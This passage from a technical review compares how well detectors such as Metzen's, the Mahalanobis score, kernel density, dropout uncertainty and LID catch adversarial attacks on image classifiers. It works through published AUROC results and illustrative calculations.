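Their CIFAR-10 classifier was a 32-layer ResNet with 91.3% accuracy, and they tried attaching the detector at several depths. For FGSM and BIM, a middle layer worked best, where the network has extracted some abstract features but still has the image's full resolution. For DeepFool, a later layer worked best. The layers may gradually amplify a small perturbation, which would help explain the difference. But size can't be the whole explanation, because a version of BIM with equally small L2 limits was also easiest to detect from the middle layer.

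That version of BIM follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and limits the L2 size of the perturbation. Its limits ranged from 0.08 to 0.31 on the 0–1 scale, which includes the 0.17 typical of Carlini–Wagner. For FGSM and ordinary BIM, the limit was between 1 and 4 grey levels, so even the FGSM perturbations were much smaller than in many later tests.

Metzen and colleagues report detector accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, where guessing gives 50%. The detectors were more than 80% accurate on every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate on those that cut it below 10%. Raising ε made an attack more damaging but also easier to detect. Metzen and colleagues rank FGSM as the weakest attack, BIM as stronger and DeepFool as relatively strong, based on both the damage each did and how hard it was to detect. The L2 versions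 were slightly stronger than the L∞ versions. This agrees with the common claim that small perturbations are harder to detect, although none of the attacks that seriously damaged the classifier came close to being undetectable.

They repeated the experiment with VGG-16 on ten ImageNet classes. Detection accuracy was at least 85% except for the L2 version of BIM at its smallest perturbation limit, where the detector never did better than chance. Yet a detector trained on the same attack at three times that limit was 78% accurate on the smaller perturbations. The activations therefore contained a usable trace that the first detector had not learned to detect. Whenever a trained detector performs poorly, failed training is a possible explanation.

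Relying on a single layer may also cause a detector to fail. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) instead trains a separate detector on every intermediate layer and combines their outputs. The combined detector's average accuracy over four attacks was 92.7% on one dataset and 90.5% on another, but averages can hide large differences between attacks.

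### Retests with Carlini–Wagner images

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the Metzen detector and tested it against attacks that were not designed to evade it. It detected FGSM and JSMA images with 99% probability. On Carlini–Wagner images, the best version they could train detected 81%, with a false-positive rate of 28%.

The detector was probably trained on examples of this attack. Carlini and Wagner write that it is trained the same way as an earlier detector in their study, for which they used Carlini–Wagner examples. JSMA's 99% also shows that changing few pixels doesn't hide an attack from this detector, though JSMA changes those pixels so much that its perturbations are large in L2 distance.

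A better-trained detector might have caught more than 81% of the attacked images. Carlini and Wagner found the detector very difficult to train and highly sensitive to its settings, and the training run on ImageNet failed. They tried different optimisers, hyperparameters and starting weights to reduce the problem. On equal numbers of clean and attacked images, 81% detection with 28% false positives is an accuracy of 76.5%. Metzen and colleagues measured over 90% accuracy for their most damaging attacks, so the Carlini–Wagner images were harder to detect, but by less than the gap between 99% and 81% suggests.

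Carlini and Wagner also tested a detector by Li and Li, which uses principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions along which data varies most and describes each point by its position along them. Li and Li apply PCA to the activations of each convolutional layer, then train a linear classifier on each layer's result. These classifiers form a cascade, which accepts an image as clean only if every classifier does.

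According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, the cascade detected more than 85% of adversarial images in Li and Li's own tests. Those tests used ImageNet and L-BFGS, an early attack that also searches for a small perturbation. The first classifier alone caught 80% with no false positives. When the training set included Carlini–Wagner images, Carlini and Wagner found that the first classifier caught 62% of such images on MNIST, with a 37% false positive rate, and 56% on CIFAR-10, with a 40% false positive rate. L-BFGS perturbations are also small, so size alone can't explain the drop. The change of dataset may account for some of it.

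A cascade raises the false positive rate because a clean image has to pass every stage. If five stages each rejected 40% of clean images independently, only 0.6⁵, or 8%, would pass all five. The full cascade rejected 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

Detection rates at different false-positive rates are hard to compare directly, so the last column below converts each one to a rough AUROC, assuming that clean and attacked scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. All three rows are for Carlini–Wagner images on CIFAR-10.

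| Detector | Input | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on images | The image | 70% | 40% | 71% |
| Metzen and colleagues | Activations of one layer | 81% | 28% | 85% |
| Li and Li, first stage | PCA of a convolutional layer | 56% | 40% | 61% |

The Metzen detector did better than the detector that used only the image, so the hidden activations probably make Carlini–Wagner perturbations easier to find. Li and Li's result shows that using hidden activations does not always help.

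### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start from the activations of clean training images. For each class k, they compute the average activations μₖ. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, which records how widely the activations spread around their class averages in each direction. If f(x) stands for the activations of a new image, its score is

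M(x) = maxₖ [ −(f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ) ]

The expression in brackets is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance from class k, and taking the maximum selects the nearest class. A low score means the image is far from every class.

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. One image differs from the nearest class average by 8 in the first activation only, and another differs by 3 in the second only. The first image has a squared Mahalanobis distance of (8/10)² = 0.64, and the second has (3/1)² = 9. The second image is far more unusual by this measure, even though it is closer to the average in ordinary distance. A small perturbation can therefore stand out if it moves the activations in a direction in which clean images hardly vary.

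The formula would be exact if each class's activations followed a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues apply this assumption to ordinary classifiers because it leads to class probabilities of the same form as softmax. This doesn't prove that real activations are Gaussian, but the team found that picking the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the network's own output.

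Before scoring an image, the full detector uses FGSM's update to shift every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the score, which separates clean from abnormal images more clearly. It also computes a score at the end of each block of layers and takes a weighted sum of these scores. For DeepFool images, scores from earlier layers often worked better than the score from the final features.

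The weights come from a logistic regression, a simple model that learns how much each score should count. Lee and colleagues trained it on a tenth of the test images, in clean, randomly noisy and attacked versions. So although the class averages and covariance come from clean images alone, the detector as a whole does learn from adversarial examples. These are its AUROCs, in percent, when it trained on the same attack as it was tested on:

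| Network and dataset | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 83.4 | 87.3 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 91.6 | 95.8 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 77.6 | 87.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 85.3 | 91.8 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.1 | 97.0 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 99.6 | 97.2 | 95.7 | 92.2 |

(The paper's introduction describes the 95.8 as a detection rate at 5% error, but its results table and discussion give it as an AUROC.)

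FGSM has the highest AUROC in every row, BIM is close behind, and the two minimum-perturbation attacks are lower. This fits the common claim that small-perturbation examples are harder to detect, and familiarity can't explain the pattern because the detector was trained on each attack.

The largest change to any one value poorly predicts how hard these images were to detect. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it averaged 0.25 for FGSM, 0.36 for DeepFool and 0.08 for Carlini–Wagner, yet DeepFool images were the hardest of the three to detect. DeepFool's average was higher than FGSM's on all six combinations of network and dataset. Lee and colleagues don't state the pixel scale. If it ran from 0 to 1, FGSM's 0.25 would be 64 grey levels, which would make FGSM much easier to detect than at the usual limit of 8.

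### The same detector on other networks

Krakover and colleagues included the Mahalanobis detector in their 2026 comparison on Tiny-ImageNet, with a limit of 8/255 for the attacks that take one. These are the AUROCs when they tuned the detector separately for each attack:

| Network | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 67.1 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 62.1 |
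| ResNet34 | 91.9 | 77.3 | 91.5 | 71.0 | 68.6 | 67.2 |
| DeiT-Small | 61.5 | 62.5 | 61.9 | 63.8 | 63.6 | 69.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 96.5 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 74.6 | 75.1 | 92.0 |

The results on ConvNeXt-Tiny show the same pattern as those of Lee and colleagues. Large perturbations, including those from Square Attack, are easy to detect, while minimum-perturbation attacks are much harder to detect.

The results are different on Wide ResNet, where the detector is nearly perfect on BIM and PGD, but its AUROC on FGSM is only 67.1%, closer to Carlini–Wagner's 55.3%. Perturbation size can't explain the gap between BIM and FGSM. Both attacks had the same limit, and FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full amount, so BIM's perturbations can't be much larger. Whether an attack takes one step or many matters more here than the size of its perturbation. On the same network, the wavelet estimator,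 which works on the image, detected FGSM better than BIM.

A possible explanation is that BIM keeps raising the loss after the predicted class has changed, which could push the activations far past the wrong class's average. FGSM's single step adds more noise to the image but may shift those activations less. Krakover and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it can't hold in general, because on ResNet34 FGSM was easier to detect than BIM. BIM's extra steps may have moved ResNet34's activations into the middle of the wrong class, where they look ordinary.

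Unchanged images explain little of the Mahalanobis detector's low AUROC on Carlini–Wagner examples for Wide ResNet. The CLIP results imply that at most 44% of the images were unchanged, and even at 44%, the detector's AUROC on the rest would be only about 59%.

DeiT-Small is a transformer, a type of network that splits the image into patches and processes them together. On this network, the detector does badly on everything, so the gap between FGSM and Carlini–Wagner disappears, and Carlini–Wagner images are slightly easier to detect.

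*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on another vision transformer. The Mahalanobis detector had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.67 for all six attacks. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. If half the test images are adversarial, a detector that flags every image scores 0.67, because it catches every attack and half its alarms are correct. Similar scores across attacks can therefore come from a detector that barely distinguishes adversarial images from clean ones.

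On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Kaul and colleagues measured a detection accuracy of 73.8% for FGSM, 73.6% for Carlini–Wagner and 91.3% for PGD. As on Wide ResNet, FGSM was close to Carlini–Wagner and well below an iterative attack. But accuracy was only 68.9% for AutoAttack, which consists mostly of iterative attacks, and 89.2% for Square Attack, so the number of steps doesn't reliably predict detection accuracy either.

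Both 2026 papers used the Mahalanobis detector as a baseline for a new method, and researchers usually have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method. Krakover and colleagues also used Tiny-ImageNet, on which Lee and colleagues did not test detecting attacks. These results are better evidence that the ranking of attacks varies between networks than of how well the detector could do on any one network.

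### Training on one attack and testing on another

A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so it matters how well a detector works on attacks outside its training set. Metzen and colleagues found that a detector trained on an attack at a large ε did poorly on the same attack at a small ε, while one trained at a small ε worked reasonably well at a large ε. Wiyatno and colleagues describe the same problem in a similar detector, for both FGSM and BIM.

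An example in which each image gets a single score shows why this might happen. Suppose clean images score around 0 and the attacked training images around 8. A detector can separate them with a threshold of 4, but images from a weaker attack that score around 2 then pass as clean. If the attacked training images had scored around 2, the threshold would have been nearer 1, and the detector would have caught both attacks.

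Metzen and colleagues then tested each of their ImageNet detectors on other attacks. The table gives each detector's accuracy in percent, with detectors in columns and attacks in rows.

| Tested on | Trained on FGSM | Trained on BIM, L∞ | Trained on BIM, L2 | Trained on DeepFool, L2 | Trained on DeepFool, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89 | 88 | 63 | 84 | 89 |
| BIM, L∞ | 84 | 87 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
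| BIM, L2 | 66 | 74 | 90 | 88 | 87 |
| DeepFool, L2 | 61 | 66 | 78 | 85 | 81 |
| DeepFool, L∞ | 80 | 83 | 69 | 83 | 91 |

Most of the apparent difficulty of detecting DeepFool's small perturbations comes from the choice of training attack. The detector trained on FGSM is 89% accurate on FGSM and only 61% accurate on the L2 version of DeepFool. But the detector trained on that version of DeepFool is 85% accurate on it and 84% accurate on FGSM.

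A detector trained on one attack may not work well on another, even when their perturbations are similar in size. The L∞ version of BIM was limited to 2 grey levels, and the L2 version to 800 on the 0–255 scale, which on a 224 × 224 photograph is a typical change of about 2.1 grey levels per value. Yet the detector trained on the L∞ version was only 74% accurate on the L2 version, and the one trained on the L2 version was 61% accurate on the L∞ version. This is probably because the L∞ version changes pixels by similar amounts, while the L2 version changes them in proportion to their influence on the classifier.

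The results were different on CIFAR-10. Detectors transferred well between the L∞ and L2 versions of the same attack. Those trained on BIM worked on FGSM and fairly well on DeepFool, but those trained on FGSM didn't transfer well to BIM, nor did those trained on DeepFool to the other attacks. Part of the reason may be that the DeepFool detectors used a later layer than the others, whereas all the ImageNet detectors used the same layer. Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones.

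The Mahalanobis detector learns only its weights and settings from attacked images, and in the original tests it generally transferred well to other attacks. When Lee and colleagues trained it on FGSM alone, its AUROC on the CIFAR-10 ResNet fell from 99.6% to 98.9% for BIM and from 95.8% to 93.9% for Carlini–Wagner. It fell much further for DeepFool, from 91.6% to 78.1% on the same network and from 95.7% to 72.2% on the SVHN ResNet. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the results for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner hardly changed.

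### Why JSMA transfers poorly

Detectors trained on FGSM examples aren't always worse at detecting small perturbations. In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) add random noise to an image and measure how much each neuron's output changes. A small classifier with 1,792 parameters then uses these changes to decide whether the image is adversarial. The method assumes that adversarial images lie near the decision boundary, where the network is more sensitive to noise.

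The table gives AUROCs for two of their CIFAR-10 networks, with the small classifier trained on either FGSM or JSMA.

| Tested on | GoogLeNet, trained on FGSM | GoogLeNet, trained on JSMA | Wide ResNet, trained on FGSM | Wide ResNet, trained on JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.74 | 96.43 | 99.95 | 99.95 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.89 | 98.43 | 95.26 | 99.48 |
| DeepFool | 99.71 | 98.01 | 98.57 | 98.03 |
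| JSMA | 89.31 | 94.15 | 90.54 | 99.72 |

On GoogLeNet, the detector trained on FGSM does as well on Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool as on FGSM. On ImageNet, it does better on both than on FGSM, with 99.7% for Carlini–Wagner and 98.1% for FGSM. The detector transfers badly to JSMA, however, with an AUROC of 89.3% on GoogLeNet and 90.5% on Wide ResNet.

Pu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between JSMA and the noise they add. JSMA changes a few pixels a lot, whereas the noise changes every pixel slightly, so it resembles an L2 attack more than an L0 attack like JSMA. A small random change to a pixel that JSMA has turned fully white does little to undo the attack.

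The mismatch can't fully explain the difficulty on Wide ResNet, where training on JSMA instead of FGSM raises the AUROC for JSMA to 99.7% with the same kind of noise. The neurons' responses differ between JSMA and clean images, but a classifier trained on FGSM doesn't pick up the difference. On GoogLeNet, the same change raises the AUROC only to 94.2%, so some difficulty remains. Pu and colleagues ran the attacks with a software library's default settings, and different settings could change how far the images are from the decision boundary.

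### What an AUROC below 50% means

Krakover and colleagues also tested a version of the Mahalanobis detector that assumes no knowledge of the attack. Its FGSM results are identical to those of the tuned version on all four networks, which suggests that they tuned the no-knowledge version on FGSM.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | BIM | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 67.1 | 82.9 | 78.6 | 54.7 | 55.1 |
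| ResNet34 | 91.9 | 13.1 | 18.6 | 38.6 | 38.2 |
| DeiT-Small | 61.5 | 60.6 | 60.5 | 47.1 | 48.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 96.5 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 59.8 | 57.5 |

On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the detector still works on PGD and BIM, but its AUROC on Carlini–Wagner falls from 74.6% to 59.8%. On ResNet34, its AUROC on PGD falls from 91.5% to 13.1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

An AUROC of 13.1% means that if we pick one PGD image and one clean image at random, the detector scores the clean one as more suspicious about 87% of the time. The detector separates the two kinds of image but ranks them in the wrong order. This can happen because it adds up scores from several layers using weights that suit one attack. In the illustration below, an attacked image deep inside the wrong class looks more normal at the late layer than a clean image does.

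| Image | Distance at early layer | Distance at late layer | Early plus late | Early minus late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| FGSM | 14 | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| PGD | 11 | 4 | 15 | 7 |

A detector trained on FGSM would learn to add the two distances, because the sum is 27 for the FGSM image and 20 for the clean image. The sum for the PGD image is only 15, so this detector would rate it as less likely to be adversarial than the clean image. A detector trained on PGD would subtract the late distance from the early one and detect PGD easily. Krakover and colleagues don't report the detectors' weights, so this example is only a possible explanation for the ResNet34 result.

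Reversing the detector's scores would raise its 13.1% on PGD to 86.9%, but it would also lower its 91.9% on FGSM to 8.1%. A defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't tell which direction to use. Without the reversal, the detector does worse on PGD than random flagging. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of clean images would catch fewer than one PGD image in a thousand.

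The same detector does less badly on Carlini–Wagner, with an AUROC of 38.6%. If an attack moves the scores in the wrong direction, a smaller shift leaves the AUROC closer to 50%, so the minimum-perturbation attack can appear easier to detect.

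## Density, dropout and local dimension scores

The Mahalanobis detector describes each class by its average activations and a spread shared by all classes. Three other scores assume less about the shape of a class. The kernel density score compares an image's activations with those of individual training images. Dropout uncertainty measures how much the prediction changes when random units are switched off. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) depends on how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance.

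Feinman and colleagues proposed the density and dropout scores as detectors. They assume that the natural images of a class fill only a thin, curved region of the space of all images, called a manifold, and that an attack pushes an image off it. The image could then end up in one of three places:

- far from the training images of the wrong class
- close to those images and close to the decision boundary
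- close to those images but far from the boundary

The density score is meant to detect images far from the wrong class, and dropout uncertainty is meant to detect images near the decision boundary. An image that is close to the wrong class and far from the boundary is hard to detect with either score.

### The kernel density score

For an image x with predicted class t, the density score is

K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

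The sum runs over the training images xᵢ of class t, |Xₜ| is their number, and φ gives the activations of the last hidden layer. The bandwidth σ sets how fast a training image's contribution fades with distance. A training image very close to x contributes almost 1 and a distant one almost 0, so a low score suggests that x may be adversarial.

Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that activations lie on a line, with the wrong class centred at 10 and the decision boundary at 5. The wrong class has three training images, at 9, 10 and 11, and σ is 2.

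| Image | Position | Contributions | Density score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, just past the boundary | 5.1 | 0.022, 0.002, 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Attacked, at the centre of the wrong class | 10 | 0.78, 1.00, 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Attacked, beyond the centre | 14 | 0.002, 0.018, 0.105 | 0.04 |
| Clean image of that class | 11.5 | 0.21, 0.57, 0.94 | 0.57 |

The score detects attacks that stop at the boundary and attacks that overshoot, but an attack that stops at the centre scores as more typical than the clean image.

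Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through successive steps of BIM. The density for the original class fell while the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the step where the predicted class changed.

If the bandwidth is too small, the density drops to almost zero in the gaps between training images, and if it is too large, it blurs the classes. The best value varies with the dataset. For a later comparison in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) chose 3.79 for MNIST, 1.0 for SVHN and 0.26 for CIFAR-10.

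### Dropout uncertainty

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Normally all units are on once training ends. The detector keeps dropout running and passes the same image through the network T times, which gives T lists of class probabilities, ŷ₁ to ŷ_T. With ȳ as their average, the uncertainty is

U(x) = (1/T) · Σ ŷᵢᵀŷᵢ − ȳᵀȳ

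The dropout score is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities across runs. It is zero if every run gives the same output, and a high value suggests that the input may be adversarial. Feinman and colleagues used 50 runs and a dropout rate of 0.5. The example below uses four runs and two classes, and lists the probability of the predicted class in each run.

| Image | Four runs | Uncertainty |
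|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95, 0.85, 0.97, 0.91 | 0.0042 |
| Attacked, near the boundary | 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.145 |
| Attacked, deep inside the wrong class | 0.99, 0.98, 1.00, 0.99 | 0.0001 |

Detection by dropout uncertainty relies on adversarial images lying where the model's prediction is unstable. If an adversarial image lies deep inside the wrong class, its prediction can be less uncertain than a clean image's, and a detector that flags high uncertainty will then rate the adversarial image as less suspicious.

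### The LID estimator

LID can be estimated from an image's k nearest neighbours. If rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour, the estimate that Ma and colleagues use is

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ/r_k) ]⁻¹

Suppose an image has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The logarithms of their ratios to the largest distance are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0, which average −0.59. The LID is the negative reciprocal of this average, 1.7. If the distances are 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.118 and the LID is 8.5. Doubling all the distances changes neither LID, because only the ratios matter, but it lowers the density.

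The two scores can therefore disagree. Ma and colleagues give an example of two points with the same density, the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance, and the same average distance to those neighbours. The normal point has an LID of 1.53, while the adversarial point has an LID of 4.36.

LID detection relies on the assumption that adversarial images lie just outside the manifold, in a region of higher dimension. The dimension would be higher there because an attack can change every pixel independently, while natural images of one class may vary in only a few ways. Ma and colleagues also expect the neighbours of an adversarial image to come from several manifolds, which together span more dimensions than any one of them.

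Their detector computes LID at every layer and combines the values, 26 for their CIFAR-10 network, with a logistic regression. To save time, it searches for neighbours among only 100 clean images, and uses the nearest 20 on CIFAR-10. The fully connected layers near the end of the network separated Carlini–Wagner images from the others much better than the convolutional layers did, and the softmax output separated them best.

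The small batch may help explain why. With ten classes, a batch of 100 has about ten images per class, so the 20 nearest neighbours must include images from other classes. If the network is confident about all of them, a clean image at the softmax output has ten neighbours at a distance of about 0.01 and ten at about 1.41, which gives an LID of 0.4. An image on the boundary between two classes has a 50% probability for each, and is about 0.7 from the images of both. If ten neighbours are at 0.70 and ten at 0.72, its LID is 71. In this simplified case, an attack that barely crosses the boundary is very easy to detect.

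### Results on CIFAR-10 and other datasets

The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10, in percent. Feinman and colleagues combined density and dropout uncertainty using logistic regression. The other columns come from Ma and colleagues.

| Attack | Density and dropout combined (Feinman) | Density (Ma) | Dropout (Ma) | LID (Ma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.2 | 64.9 | 70.5 | 82.4 |
| BIM-A | 81.1 | 68.4 | 81.6 | 82.5 |
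| BIM-B | 95.4 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| JSMA | 91.5 | 85.8 | 87.4 | 95.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 92.2 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 98.9 |

FGSM is the hardest attack to detect in both comparisons and for every score in the table. The AUROCs for Carlini–Wagner are 16 to 27 points higher. This is the reverse of the common claim that small-perturbation examples are harder to detect than FGSM examples.

Feinman's Carlini–Wagner images came from the L0 version of the attack, so they provide little evidence about perturbations that are small in L2. Ma and colleagues' result is more informative because their Carlini–Wagner perturbations had an average L2 size of 0.37, about a seventh of FGSM's. That size is consistent with the L2 version, which the example commands in their code repository, *lid adversarial subspace detection* (2018), also use.

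The two comparisons aren't independent, though. Ma and colleagues built on Feinman's code and also used a 12-layer convolutional network, and their FGSM perturbations had the same average L2 size as Feinman's. The agreement between the two comparisons shows that the result is reproducible, but not that it holds for other networks.

Both groups also added random noise to clean images, as much as the attack had added, and counted the noisy images as harmless. This made the task harder than telling attacked images from clean ones, because a detector that reacts to any disturbance would do badly.

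On SVHN, LID scores 97.6% on both FGSM and Carlini–Wagner, although FGSM's perturbations were about twelve times as long. BIM-A is the hardest attack to detect there, at 87.6%. On MNIST, the hardest attack to detect with LID is JSMA, at 92.2%, compared with 96.9% for FGSM and 99.2% for Carlini–Wagner. FGSM isn't always the hardest attack to detect, but in these two studies Carlini–Wagner was never noticeably harder to detect than FGSM, on any dataset or with any score.

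In Ma and colleagues' MNIST tests, the dropout detector had an AUROC of 32.4% for FGSM after training on FGSM. This is strange because a detector with a single input can learn that either high or low values are suspicious, so it should not end up far below 50% on the attack it trained on. Feinman and colleagues had found that 92% of FGSM images on the same dataset had higher uncertainty than the originals. A few extreme training values may have led the detector to treat the wrong end of the range as suspicious, but Ma and colleagues don't discuss this.

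### Why FGSM images may be hard for these scores

Feinman and colleagues also compared each attacked CIFAR-10 image with its own original:

| Attack | Share with higher uncertainty | Share with lower density |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| BIM-A | 83.4% | 76.4% |
| BIM-B | 4.0% | 98.8% |
| JSMA | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner (L0 version) | 92.9% | 92.4% |

FGSM changes the scores less consistently than the other attacks. Uncertainty fell for a quarter of its images, and density rose for three in ten. A fixed ε may well be the cause, because it moves some images just past the decision boundary and others far beyond it.

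A mixture like this is difficult for any detector with one threshold. Suppose half the attacked images are more uncertain than every clean image and the other half are less uncertain than every clean image. The AUROC is then 50%, although two thresholds would separate the groups perfectly. Carlini–Wagner with κ = 0 brings almost every image right to the boundary, so uncertainty changes in the same direction for most of them.

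### Detectors trained on FGSM alone

Ma and colleagues then trained each detector only on FGSM images and tested it on all five attacks. These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10:

| Score | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 64.9 | 69.2 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 91.2 |
| Dropout | 70.5 | 81.7 | 2.65 | 86.8 | 91.3 |
| LID | 82.4 | 82.3 | 91.6 | 89.9 | 93.3 |

All three detectors were trained only on FGSM but do better on Carlini–Wagner, so a lack of suitable training images can't explain FGSM's low AUROCs. LID does drop from 98.9% to 93.3% on Carlini–Wagner when trained on FGSM, probably because the logistic regression learns different weights for the 26 layers. Density and dropout have only one input each, so the training attack can change little except which direction counts as adversarial.

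After training on FGSM, the dropout detector has an AUROC of 2.65% on BIM-B because it ranks the images in reverse, as the Mahalanobis detector did on ResNet34. It learned to associate high uncertainty with adversarial examples, but BIM-B images have unusually low uncertainty. Reversing its scores would give 97.35%, almost the same as the 97.32% it reached when trained on BIM-B itself.

Lee and colleagues found the same reversal on other networks. They tested a detector that combines density with the highest class probability, another measure of certainty. When trained on FGSM, the detector had an AUROC for BIM on CIFAR-10 of 3.1% with a DenseNet and 16.2% with a ResNet. When trained on BIM, it reached 96.8% and 82.3%.

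### BIM-A and BIM-B as a controlled test

BIM-A and BIM-B differ only in where they stop, so comparing them is the closest thing to a controlled test of how stopping at the boundary affects detection. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of distance past the boundary from that of perturbation size, because both grow with further steps.

On CIFAR-10, continuing the same attack past the boundary made the perturbation larger and the images easier to detect with every score. The AUROC rose from 81.1% to 95.4% for Feinman's combined detector, from 68.4% to 98.7% for density and from 82.5% to 99.8% for LID. On MNIST, however, the combined detector's AUROC fell from 97.2% to 82.1%.

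The scores detect BIM-B for different reasons. The uncertainty on BIM-B examples exceeds the clean value in only 4% of cases, because after many further steps the prediction barely depends on which units are on. Ma and colleagues, who ran BIM-B for 50 steps, also think it went so far past the boundary that dropping half the activations barely changed the prediction.

Density falls below the clean value for 98.8% of BIM-B images. The attack seems to have moved these images past the centre of the wrong class, like the image at 14 in the density example. Nothing in BIM-B makes it stop where the training images of that class lie.

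Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, report results on a 32-layer ResNet that fit this explanation. One detector treated images with a low highest class probability as suspicious, and another used density. For BIM on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.0% with the class probability and 100.0% with density. The network assigned higher confidence to the attacked images than to almost any clean image, but their activations were far from those of the training data.

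BIM-A and BIM-B also show that perturbation size alone doesn't determine how detectable an attack is. On CIFAR-10, Feinman's FGSM perturbations were larger than either BIM version's, but FGSM was harder to detect than both. In Ma's tests, BIM-A and Carlini–Wagner had similar L2 sizes, 0.48 and 0.37, but LID scored 82.5% on BIM-A and 98.9% on Carlini–Wagner. BIM-A's last step may take an image some way past the boundary, while Carlini–Wagner keeps pulling it back, but none of these studies measured the difference.

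### The reverse order on other networks

Lee and colleagues compared their Mahalanobis detector with LID and with the combination of density and highest class probability. These are the CIFAR-10 results for detectors trained on each attack:

| Score and network | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID, DenseNet | 98.2 | 99.7 | 85.1 | 80.1 |
| LID, ResNet | 99.7 | 96.3 | 88.5 | 82.2 |
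| Density and class probability, DenseNet | 86.0 | 96.8 | 68.1 | 58.7 |
| Density and class probability, ResNet | 81.2 | 82.3 | 81.1 | 55.9 |

Here Carlini–Wagner is the hardest attack to detect in every row. Compared with Ma's tests, LID's AUROC is 16 or 17 points higher for FGSM and 17 to 19 points lower for Carlini–Wagner. So results for the same score on the same dataset can either support or contradict the claim that small-perturbation examples are harder to detect than FGSM examples.

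One likely reason is the choice of layers. Ma and colleagues included the fully connected layers and the softmax output when they computed LID, and Carlini–Wagner images stood out most there. Lee and colleagues computed LID at the end of each block of the network, which left out the softmax output, where an image on the decision boundary is easiest to recognise.

The Carlini–Wagner images may also have been different. On their ResNet, Pang and colleagues found that the highest class probability alone had an AUROC of 99.5% for Carlini–Wagner with κ = 0, since images on the boundary have very low confidence. Lee's combined detector had access to the same kind of probability but reached only 55.9% and 58.7%, which is hard to explain if the images sat on the boundary. They may well have gone past it, because the attack objective that Lee and colleagues give has no κ and keeps rewarding a higher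 loss after the predicted class has changed.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Pang and colleagues used κ = 0 and also found FGSM easier to detect with density, at 99.7% against 95.3% for Carlini–Wagner. The network may be part of the reason. ResNets and DenseNets normally use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training. In slides about their paper, Ma and colleagues report that they also tested LID on CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation. FGSM was again the hardest attack to detect, at 88.6%, compared with 95.3% for BIM and 98.8% for Carlini–Wagner, so batch normalisation alone doesn't reverse the order. Raising κ hardly changed the Carlini–Wagner figure.

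The size of FGSM's perturbation may also matter. Lee doesn't state the pixel scale, but if it ran from 0 to 1, Lee's FGSM perturbation was four or five times as large as Feinman's on CIFAR-10.

### The conflict over density

Feinman and colleagues found that 92.4% of Carlini–Wagner images on CIFAR-10 had a lower density than their originals. Carlini and Wagner repeated the comparison with their own attack and found that 80% had a higher density. They concluded that the density detector can't work on CIFAR-10, although it detected their images on MNIST.

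Other groups report AUROCs instead of the share of images whose density rose, but the two can be compared. Suppose 80% of attacked images have a higher density than their originals. The detector does best if these images rise only slightly and come from the 80% of originals with the lowest densities. A random one of them then has a lower density than a random clean image 60% of the time. If the remaining 20% fall below every clean image, the AUROC is

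0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68

So a detector that flags low-density inputs can't exceed 68% AUROC in Carlini and Wagner's experiment. The table shows how the other CIFAR-10 results compare.

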